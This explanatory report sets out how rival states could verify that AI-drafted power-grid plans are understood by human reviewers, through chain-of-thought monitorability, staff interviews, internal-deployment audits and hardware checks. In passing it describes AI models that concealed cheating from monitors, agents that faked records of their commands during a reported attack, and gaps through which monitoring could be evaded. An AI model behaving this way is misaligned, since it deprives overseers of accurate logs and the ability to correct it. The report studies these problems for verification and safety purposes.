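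Each company would also publish a policy that explains which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them was safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose roughly how much they invest in the risky designs, for example as a share of their research computing power. A rival could then see a change coming before it reached a product. Companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood Research thinks the public interest justifies this.

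The audit of existing disclosures gives an idea of how far companies are from this. The original version, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, treated outsiders' access to the chain of thought separately from its four indicators. The updated version, which covers disclosures up to mid-October, makes that access a fifth indicator and adds details of the architecture. The five indicators answer these questions:

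| Question | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- |
| Can qualified outsiders see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture? | All partial |
| Can people read the chain of thought? | All partial |
| Does it reflect the model's actual reasoning? | All partial |
| How much harmful behaviour does the monitor miss? | All partial |
| How much does the chain of thought help, compared with seeing only actions? | All full |

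The paper's headline finding is that no developer covers the full set, but the results are better than that suggests, since all three companies disclose something on every point. However, each uses its own tests and definitions, so nobody can rank their models by comparing the reports. Most of the figures come from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification organisation. It also notes that OpenAI released Astra despite the criticism, which suggests that embarrassment alone may not preserve monitorability.

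Outside evaluators have already had some of the access an inspector would need. Developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for a pilot assessment of their internal models. Google DeepMind says it may share them when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic would generally try to share relevant facts about architecture with outside evaluators, but warns of a high risk of leaks. None of these evaluators worked for a rival, so a developer would probably accept a trusted third party far more readily than an inspector from the other state.

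### Training monitorability back in

Falling monitorability may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models to be monitorable, as they already train them to be helpful. In their method, a model writes several chains of thought for each prompt, each with its own answer. A chain is rewarded if it makes its own answer more likely than the group's chains do on average.

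If the planning model wrote only "choose safe relay settings", it would receive little reward, because that sentence fits hundreds of plans. A passage that named the settings and worked through the checks would receive more, because it would fit one plan much better than the others. The method also penalises changes in which answers follow from a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words private meanings. Training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool a particular one.

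In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained an open-weight model to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered its average monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method then recovered 56.3% of the loss, raising the score to about 3.66, while the model kept about 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the training had not covered, the method recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

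A harder test involved a small model that had learned to conceal cheating on programming tasks. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the retraining and 37.4% afterwards, so it still missed more than six cases in ten. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. On the measure devised by Guan and colleagues, the score rose from about 0.01 to 0.36, the latter being better than random guessing.

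In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, their summary for other safety researchers, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add that the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose chains of thought nobody had deliberately degraded. *Learning to Be Monitored*, by a different team, proposes a second training recipe. However, neither experiment described above used a model as capable as Astra, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't become better at manipulating its chain of thought.

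The method rewards reasoning that predicts the answer, but reasoning can predict the relay settings perfectly without showing the grid inspector why the model chose them over another safe set. Anwar and colleagues did find that their gains came with more faithful reasoning, which is encouraging. The two states could therefore require this kind of training for any model that drafts grid plans, but the inspector would still have to test each new version by adding hidden influences on its choices, such as an instruction to favour one company's power stations.

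## Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers

Somebody at the grid operator would know if a manager had told the reviewer to stop asking questions and sign, but an inspector would not find this in the model's chain of thought. The inspector could learn of it by interviewing staff, who may reveal a breach without meaning to, or from a whistleblower who reports it deliberately.

### Asking about one decision

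Interviewers learn more by choosing one decision, asking several people separately what happened, and comparing their accounts with each other and with the sealed records. Anyone who lies then has to guess what colleagues will say about details that nobody thought to rehearse. Asking "Have you ever approved a plan you didn't understand?" is less useful, because honest reviewers, liars, and people who overrate their own understanding will all say no.

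For the repair of the high-voltage line, the inspector could interview staff in this order:

| Person | Sample question | What to compare the answer with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control-room operator | The crew arrived late. What did you do while you waited, and whom did you phone? | Command log and phone records |
| Engineer who runs the planning model | How many versions of this plan did the model draft, and who saw them? | The third party's numbered fingerprints |
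| Reviewer | Which step gave you the most trouble, and how did you settle it? | Simulator log and questions to the AI |
| Executive | When did a reviewer last hold up a repair, and what did the delay cost? | Reviewers' accounts and the work schedule |

The inspector should interview people who saw what happened first, so that their answers can inform the questions for the people who gave the orders. The first three interviews should take place on the same day, before colleagues can compare accounts. The inspector should choose interviewees from the shift rota instead of accepting the operator's suggestions.

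Suppose the executive says reviewers send back about one plan in ten, or roughly 100 plans a year. That is about five for each of the twenty reviewers. If none of the reviewers can describe a plan they sent back, the executive is either lying or badly informed, and the inspector should look at the review files. A single mismatch means much less, because honest people forget details and mix up dates. Accounts that match word for word may be a worse sign, since staff may have rehearsed them together.

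*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends semi-structured interviews with key staff at AI developers, in which the interviewer asks a set of core questions but can follow up on the answers. A friendly tone probably helps. A US general involved in interviewing former Iraqi commanders told DefenceTalk that asking where they were on a particular night made them inhibited, and that he learned more by asking how they had made decisions.

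### How well people detect lies

An inspector probably can't reliably spot liars just by watching them. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying, usually without any aid. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

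At those rates, an inspector who interviewed 100 people, ten of them liars, would suspect about five of the liars and 35 of the honest people. A person under suspicion would have about a 12% chance of being a liar, up from 10% before the interview. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening either, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff. Scher still thinks that a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

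Later experiments had better results when interviewers relied on what people said instead of how they looked. In 2009 Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together at a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying. Answers to the expected questions did not reveal which ones. When the interviewers made unexpected requests, such as asking each person to draw the restaurant's layout, comparing the two people's answers identified up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

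Maria Hartwig and colleagues found in 2006 that holding back evidence also helps. Police trainees questioned mock suspects, some of whom had stolen a wallet. Trainees who had learned to ask for the suspect's story before revealing the evidence judged 85% of the suspects correctly, against 56% for those without this training. The grid inspector could ask about the relay at the fourth substation before mentioning that the log shows a setting of 6 instead of 5. The operator has that log too and may have coached its staff, so readings that only the inspector holds would work better.

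These rates are probably too optimistic for a dispute between states. The people in the experiments had little time to prepare and little to lose. A government could coach its engineers for weeks, although it would have to prepare them for questions about any of 1,000 plans.

### Private interviews in Iraq

UN weapons inspectors tried to interview scientists in Iraq in the months before the 2003 invasion. Iraq said it had destroyed its banned weapons but lacked documents to prove it, so the inspectors wanted to talk to the people who had done the work. USINFO (2002) reported that Security Council resolution 1441 gave them the formal right to interview people inside or outside the country with no Iraqi official present.

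In January 2003, UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that UN inspectors in Iraq had requested private interviews with 13 people and held none. One man came to the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. Reuters reported that the UN inspection commission, UNMOVIC, had held three private interviews by 18 February. On 7 March its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that ten of 38 people had accepted the commission's terms, seven of them in the previous week. He added that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, and that the commission would soon ask for interviews abroad (Al-Bab published the text).

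Inspectors in Iraq conducted 14 of the 54 interviews they requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Iraq also supplied 31 lists of scientists, but only five contained the names of experts who had handled or destroyed banned materials. Some of those experts had helped destroy anthrax, which was one of the most important open questions, but the inspectors left the country before they could interview them.

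The inspectors could learn little from scientists' refusals to be interviewed alone. Even a scientist with nothing to hide had reason to want an official in the room who could confirm that they had said nothing disloyal. The inspectors' right to a private interview did not protect people who would still be living in Iraq afterwards.

This also hurt Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* accepts that Iraq stopped producing chemical weapons in 1991, so denials on that point were true. But Iraq had given inspectors so much false information in the early years that removing their doubts became almost impossible. A grid operator that keeps its promise therefore has its own reason to want its staff to speak freely, since the inspector will discount any denial made under pressure.

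After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) could question former officials in custody. Some played down their part because they might face prosecution, while others spoke fairly candidly and at length. For the grid agreement, this suggests that a reviewer who admits to signing a plan unread should not lose their job for it, since the threat of dismissal would give those who know the most the strongest reason to stay quiet.

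### A room that both states can accept

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a permanent treaty that nearly every state has joined, gives inspectors a weaker right to interview facility staff, which Scher cites as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. Representatives of the inspected state are present at the interviews and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. Such interviews may be enough to learn how a chemical plant works, but staff are unlikely to reveal in front of those representatives that a manager told them to lie.

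*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a similar weakness. The United States and China would interview people who had done banned kinds of AI research or now worked on something close to it. The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If the overseer can hear the answers, this arrangement would recreate much of the problem in Iraq. In another version of the treaty, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It gives the interviews to an international agency and does not mention an overseer from the home state.

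*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes interviewing staff in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and estimates that countries could arrange this within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the inspected side regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspector has secured, perhaps near their office. All visits would last the same length of time, so a manager could not identify a whistleblower by who stayed longest. If the grid operator's twenty reviewers each spent two hours there twice a year, the visits would take 80 working hours a year.

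The operator could reasonably worry that inspectors would ask its engineers how to black out the country. Baker and colleagues would limit conversations to agreed topics and tell employees what the inspector may ask, so that employees could report improper pressure. They also describe a way to check secret declarations, in which an employee reads the employer's declarations on a guarded computer while representatives of both sides stay in the room but cannot see the screen. At the grid operator, a control-room worker could read the declared list of plans this way and say whether anything was missing, without the inspector seeing the plans. A representative of the operator could also watch an interview through a window without hearing it.

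### Rewards, asylum and the law

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and some assurance about what will happen afterward. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid retaliation against them and their families, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would prevent them from reporting, and offer them asylum and safe travel. The asylum offer has precedents in US law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

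Financial rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Scher, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement between two states might not involve fines, so they would need to set up a reward fund in advance. MIRI's draft warns that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. Rewards also tempt people to invent breaches, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that somebody can confirm independently. The grid inspector could often do this by checking the sealed record or testing the reviewer.

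Existing law does little to help a foreign inspector. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

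A foreign inspector is not on that list. A grid operator that rents its model isn't a developer under SB 53, so the law wouldn't protect its reviewers. Most opaque plans also wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through particular kinds of AI misuse or failure.

The law may still help if a developer wrote the promise about comprehensible plans into its published safety framework, because the law requires large developers to follow these frameworks. A protected employee could then probably report a breach to the Attorney General, but the rival state would hear of it only if the Attorney General passed it on. An employee who went straight to the rival with details of a grid's defenses might face espionage charges, and a state law cannot stop a federal prosecution.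 Both governments would therefore need to legalize reporting to the inspector before anyone could safely do it.

### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes as two of six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. A third, national intelligence, also depends largely on people. They argue mainly that large groups struggle to keep secrets. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are also cheap, need no new technology, and can expose attempts to tamper with technical checks, because the people involved in the tampering may disclose it.

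Baker and colleagues are much less sure how well these methods would work. A state could share the secret with only a few carefully chosen people and watch them closely, or find accomplices who lie well. Better lie detection might help, but they do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it.

To see how much the number of people matters, suppose that anyone who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. This figure is an assumption, as nobody has measured it for AI agreements. If *n* people know and each decides independently, then

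> chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With three people, this is 1 − 0.857, or about 14%. With 100 people it is over 99%.

In reality, people in the same organisation have the same bosses and many of the same fears. Suppose that in nine organisations out of ten, staff are too loyal or too frightened for anyone to report, while in the tenth each person who knows has a 50% chance of reporting. The average is still 5% per person, but the results are very different:

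| Breach at the operator or its supplier | People who know | Chance of a report if people decide independently | Chance if it depends on the organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reviewer knowingly signs a plan they don't understand | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| A manager, a shift leader and an engineer carry out a plan without a record | 3 | 14% | 9% |
| A manager tells all twenty reviewers to sign plans unread | 21 | 66% | 10% |
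| The developer exceeds the agreed limit on opaque serial depth | 100 | 99% | 10% |

Going from 21 people to 100 makes almost no difference in the last column, because the extra people work in the same climate as the rest. The real figures probably lie between the two columns. An operator that cheats deliberately would push them towards the last column by choosing accomplices who are unlikely to talk.

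Using an opaque plan in secret may take very few accomplices, whereas training a large model in secret takes many engineers and a lot of equipment. The operator needs only a reviewer's signature, because control room staff who see an approved plan with a valid fingerprint have no reason to suspect anything. If the reviewer wrongly believes that they understood the plan, nobody knows about the breach. Offers of rewards or asylum will then produce no reports, and only a comprehension test is likely to reveal the breach.

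This also helps in judging Redwood Research's suggestion that interviews and a reporting channel could be enough to verify a model's depth without showing outsiders its design. Redwood Research has not tested this, but depth suits the method because it follows from a design that many engineers know and that stays the same for as long as the company uses the model. The Astra leak shows that such facts can get out, and an interviewer can ask ten engineers separately how many layers the model has and how often it reuses them. There is no similar figure to ask about when checking whether one reviewer understood a particular plan, so the suggestion is much more convincing for a design rule than for the promise that the AI acts only on plans humans can understand.

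The two states can increase the number of people who would know about any cheating. Scher describes a measure in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the organisation is following the rules, but expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent cheat. The grid operator could also rotate reviewers and let control-room staff read the reviewer's reasons before they act. The staff on duty could then report any reason that made no sense.

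A single well-placed person can matter more than you would expect from these numbers. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industries and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan in 1995. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors then questioned Iraq's information more closely and increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. Kamel also revealed that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting banned work. He returned to Iraq the next year and was dead within days.

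Automation may leave fewer people to interview. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work of engineers who can now report a breach, although managers and maintenance staff would probably remain. They suggest that developers could train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would know it had been removed and could become a whistleblower.

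## Auditing AI used inside the organisation

Comprehension tests, sealed records and interviews all start from a plan that the inspector knows about. The grid operator may also use AI for decisions that never become a numbered plan, such as which line to rebuild first. This is part of its internal deployment, which means the use of AI systems, including unreleased models, within an organisation's own operations. An inspector has to find out which decisions these systems affect before asking whether people understood what the systems proposed.

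### Plans that never leave the building

Internal deployment matters most at the companies that build AI, because their strongest models may be unavailable to outsiders. Customers and independent researchers soon find some of a released model's faults, but they never see what an unreleased model advises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own complex work, often with a lot of autonomy. These AI agents may run with fewer safeguards than public ones and have access to the company's code, its safety tests and the computers that train its next models.

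Suppose an AI company's unreleased model reads 300 experiment reports and recommends moving half of the company's computing power to a different research programme. The managers agree, and the change takes effect the next morning. A rival might notice nothing until a better model comes out a year later. If none of the managers can explain why the model recommended that programme, the company has acted on an opaque plan that may have led to its next model.

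Much of the activity in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that safeguards it already used in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

### From a list of systems to a single decision

The audit starts with a list. The operator names every AI system it uses, including AI features inside other software, and everyone who has an account. The inspector then works out which decisions each system can affect. The result might look like this (the details are invented):

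| System | Users | Decisions it can affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning model | 4 planners and 20 reviewers | Line repairs, power stations, relay settings |
| Demand forecaster | Control room | When power stations start |
| Coding agent | 12 software engineers | How the control room's software carries out commands |
| General chatbot | 600 office staff | Anything they ask about, including which line to rebuild first |

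An operator asked to list its "planning systems" might have named only the planning model. But if a fixed rule starts a power station whenever forecast demand passes 9,000 megawatts, a forecast of 9,050 will start one without any reviewer seeing a plan. The draft clause applies when an AI system chose a step in the plan, so the two states should settle in advance whether making a forecast counts as choosing a step. The coding agent could change how the control room carries out every approved plan without altering the plans.

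Job titles are a poor guide to what a system can affect, so the inspector should ask for every account that can change the relay settings and check which belong to software. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators also test whether AI agents can get hold of credentials, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. A chatbot that can't change anything still matters if the people who can follow its advice, so the inspector has to ask staff what they use it for.

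Next, the inspector matches the list against access logs and computing use. Suppose the planning model processes about 500,000 tokens for each plan, so that 1,000 declared plans account for 500 million tokens a year. If the vendor's invoices show 800 million, the operator has to explain the other 300 million, which would be enough for 600 more plans. The excess may be innocent, because planners redraft plans and reviewers ask the model questions. The draft clause requires the operator to keep those questions and answers, so the inspector can count their tokens.

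Logs can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. In March 2026 the evaluator METR tested part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor it. The system also missed requests that agents passed to other agents. An inspector can look for such gaps by sending test requests through each of the operator's systems and checking that they appear in the logs.

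A high coverage figure can also mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If a company's agents make 10 million requests a day, 0.1% is 10,000, so the inspector should ask which activities are unmonitored as well as how many.

The investigators of that attack estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques to fake the record of their commands and the results. The grid inspector should therefore compare the planning model's logs with records that the model can't write to, such as the vendor's invoices and the readings at substations.

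In the last step, the inspector draws a random sample of decisions, similar to how the sealed records are sampled, and traces each one back to its source. Sampling decisions is better than sampling AI outputs because an operator that hides its use of a system will hide the outputs too. The decisions can be drawn from board minutes, budget changes and work orders.

Suppose one of them is the board's decision in April to delay rebuilding a line by two years. The board relied on a paper that ranked lines by risk. An analyst made the ranking in a spreadsheet, using a failure probability for each line supplied by a chatbot. If the analyst can't say what those probabilities were based on, the board acted on numbers that nobody at the operator understood.

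The draft clause would not make this a breach, because it covers switching, power stations and relay settings but not investment. The two states could accept that gap for a grid, but two AI companies could not accept a similar one, because the plans that matter most to them concern research and strategy, where it is much harder to say what counts as a plan.

Some audit trails will end with an employee who says the idea was their own. The inspector can ask for notes and drafts, but cannot rule out that the employee got it from a chatbot at home.

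### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues offer a framework for this problem. Declared use is the AI use that the inspected party has reported to the inspector, and undeclared use is the rest. Their framework divides verification into four tasks, two for each kind of use. For the model that drafted the line repair, the inspector would have to check that:

1. the declared model really produced the plan, from the declared input;
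2. that model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a monitorability test;
3. the known data centres did no work that the other side left out of its declarations;
4. the other side has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The framework covers computing on a large scale, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose use hardware, and each can help with both declared and undeclared use:

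| Method | Checking declared use | Finding undeclared use in a known data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features built into AI chips | The chip logs what it ran, and the inspector compares the log with the declaration | The log has gaps, or entries that match no declaration |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | The data fit the job that the other side declared | Some of the data fit no declared job |
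| Power sensors, together with a small set of trusted chips | The trusted chips repeat a sample of declared jobs and get the same results | The chips used more power than the declared jobs explain |

Chip features could show the most about what a chip is doing, but they depend on suppliers that a rival may not trust, and some chips might need replacing. Data centres could add network taps to the chips they already have, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Power sensors can also go into existing buildings, but probably need a separate group of trusted computers to analyse their readings. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

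An inspector could use power sensors to check what a data centre's owner declares. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. Suppose its owner declares jobs that used 70 million of them, but the inspector estimates from power readings that the chips were busy for 80 million. The undeclared 10 million chip-hours equal about 1,140 chips running all year, enough for a sizeable secret project.

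Measuring total computing use is a reasonable check for secret training runs but a very poor one for secret plans. If drafting one grid plan takes a full chip-hour, 1,000 secret plans would take about 0.001% of the year's total, too little for a power reading accurate to within 1% to detect.

A more detailed record would help. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism, proposes network taps that could provide evidence identifying every run of a model. Its first example of a rule that rival states might want to verify is similar to the grid agreement. Under this rule, the states would keep chains of thought monitorable, and would not develop advanced models with neuralese designs or put such models in charge of high-stakes decisions. The draft describes using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation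 to catch.

A grid plan that no reviewer reads would be this kind of violation, because the model and the chips would both be legitimate. With the taps in place, the inspector could look for every output that resembles a grid plan and ask for the matching sealed approval. But the operator rents its model, so the taps would have to go into the vendor's data centre, and the vendor's government might refuse to allow them.

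If all this equipment worked perfectly, it could show that a particular version of the planning model ran on particular chips on Monday morning, received the operator's grid data and produced the file with the eleven switching steps. It could also catch a vendor that passed the monitorability test with one model and supplied the operator with another. But it could not show whether the reviewer understood the file on Wednesday, because Baker and colleagues limit their methods to rules about models, data and code.

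### Checking without seeing the secrets

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. The racks in a data centre would look and sound much the same whether the chips were drafting a repair plan or designing an attack on a neighbour's grid. The owner could also show a harmless program on the screen while the chips ran something else.

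The obvious solution is to let the inspector copy everything, but the files would include the operator's grid data, the vendor's model and other customers' work. Cryptography offers another option. As Lawfare explains, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with proof that the right program ran on the right data. At the grid operator, it might work like this:

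1. The two states write a program that compares plans, approvals and command logs, and both read its code.
2. The operator loads its sealed records. The program recalculates their fingerprints and checks them against the third party's copies.
3. The program reports that 997 of the 1,000 plans had an approval before the first command, and that three did not.
4. The inspector receives those figures and the proof, but none of the plans.

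Like the sealed records it reads, the program can't reveal a plan that nobody recorded or a signature on an unread plan.

An inspector who could ask any yes-or-no question would need only 20 to learn every relay setting, because each well-chosen question can halve the million possible combinations. The two states should therefore agree on the questions in advance. The scheme in the working draft uses fingerprints and random checks much as the sealed records do, but the data the inspector picks go into a sealed-off computer that can disclose only what both sides agreed beforehand.

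The same method could let a rival run comprehension tests without receiving the operator's grid model. A program that both sides trust could hold the grid model, mark the reviewers' predictions against it, and report only their scores. Someone would still have to sit with the reviewers to check that they answered without help.

How soon states could rely on this depends on how sensitive the data are. The Oxford Martin initiative says private computation already works on a limited scale for less sensitive data, using features of recent NVIDIA chips, but will need serious investment to work for the most sensitive data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the initiative's detailed report, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a scheme that puts verification hardware in each data centre and runs the private computations in a separate data centre checked by both sides. They judge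 that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that a treaty might have to cover AI used by militaries and intelligence agencies.

Rival states would probably combine several of these methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes three complementary approaches: oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the grid agreement, oversight could include the audit, the interviews and the comprehension tests. Proof could come from the private computation, and infrastructure could mean the taps and sensors in the vendor's data centre. Only oversight would show the inspector whether reviewers understood the plans, and it is the most intrusive approach for the people being inspected.

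### What the law requires

Several current laws on advanced AI models cover internal use or outside audits, but none requires a company to show that its staff understood an AI's plan. An agreement between rivals could build on these laws.

California's SB 53 goes furthest on internal use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a large developer's published safety framework must cover models that only its employees use. Before using a frontier model extensively internally, the developer must assess the risks, including the risk that the model gets around internal oversight, and explain why its safeguards are adequate. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

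A rival would see little of this. The California Assembly notes in its bill analysis that lawmakers removed a duty to publish the assessments of internal models and that the summaries are confidential. Developers may also redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

People disagree about how well the state can check what it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection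 matters more to a rival, who would want regular inspections rather than just the possibility of one.

New York and Illinois have followed California's example. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As Charnock and colleagues note, Illinois's SB 315 also requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit independently whether they comply with the law's safety framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says these audits begin in 2028 and are the first that any state has required. If a developer put the promise about comprehensible plans into its framework, the auditor would probably have to examine it.

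Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It is unclear how far the code applies inside a company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for the attack. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

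The White House accord is voluntary. Stan reports that, besides hiring an outside auditor, the six companies have promised to form an internal team by the end of December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

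Outsiders have only recently begun to examine internal use of AI on site. For METR's review at Anthropic, one person spent three weeks testing a subset of the company's monitoring systems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the Hugging Face attack. They worked through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages the agents had posted to one another. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of about $400,000.

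These reviews found real faults, which is good evidence that inspectors can learn something useful in a short visit. Both looked at how well the companies controlled their agents, but neither tested whether staff understood the agents' plans. The findings may also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

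The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to letting evaluators work inside their companies. In November, OpenAI announced its first group: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research will place six staff at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls, including during internal deployment, and check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo Research also has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. An inspector should ask for the same right, since a report that finds no problems means little if readers don't know what the inspector couldn't see.

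OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which are a small part of what its models do.

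Methods from older kinds of inspection can give outsiders more access without giving away secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room and can read a bank's systems but not change them. International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points within declared facilities. The inspected state must approve each inspector by name and can send someone to accompany them. The grid operator could accept all of these conditions, as long as the other state's inspectors still chose which decisions to trace.

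Competing AI companies have not yet given each other even this much access. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's models. The agreement would have covered only their public models.

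## Searching for concealed use of opaque plans

Suppose one of the grid operator's engineers uses an AI system at home to produce new relay settings for six substations. The settings pass every check in the simulator, but the engineer can't explain one of them and submits the plan as their own work. The draft clause doesn't cover plans that people make without AI, so no reviewer has to approve it. If the operator's managers encourage this or deliberately avoid asking, the operator could keep acting on opaque plans without any irregularities in its sealed records, access logs or invoices.

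### Why hiding a plan is easy

Drafting a plan takes very little computing. For each token it reads or writes, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter (an internal number it uses for that token). A model with a trillion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^18 operations for a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 250 million times as large.

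Baker and colleagues designed their hardware checks to catch thousands of chips running for months. The table compares a plan with work on that scale, assuming chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed:

| Job | Operations | Equivalent time on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plan of a million tokens | 2 × 10^18 | 83 minutes |
| 1,000 such plans | 2 × 10^21 | 58 days |
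| 2,000 chips running for 90 days | 6 × 10^24 | 490 years |
| A large training run | 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 years |

Generating plans would take longer in practice, because chips usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training, and a model this large needs several chips at once. But even if a hundred AI agents each used a million tokens on the same plan, the total would be about six days on one chip.

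Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the less it can have left for forbidden work. If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips accounted for 99.9% of a year's chip-hours, 87,600 would remain. Those would cover only about 0.03% of the training run in the table, but they would be enough for about 63,000 plans.

The chips also have plenty of permitted work to do. Harack and colleagues note that it is very hard to tell reliably what kind of job is running, even with good data on hardware use and no attempt at concealment. Detecting the use of opaque plans requires a still finer distinction, because a model could do exactly the same computation for an operator that studied the resulting plan until its reviewers understood it and for one that just carried it out.

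A person who has read a model's advice can act on it under their own name and, if an inspector later asks why, invent a plausible reason.

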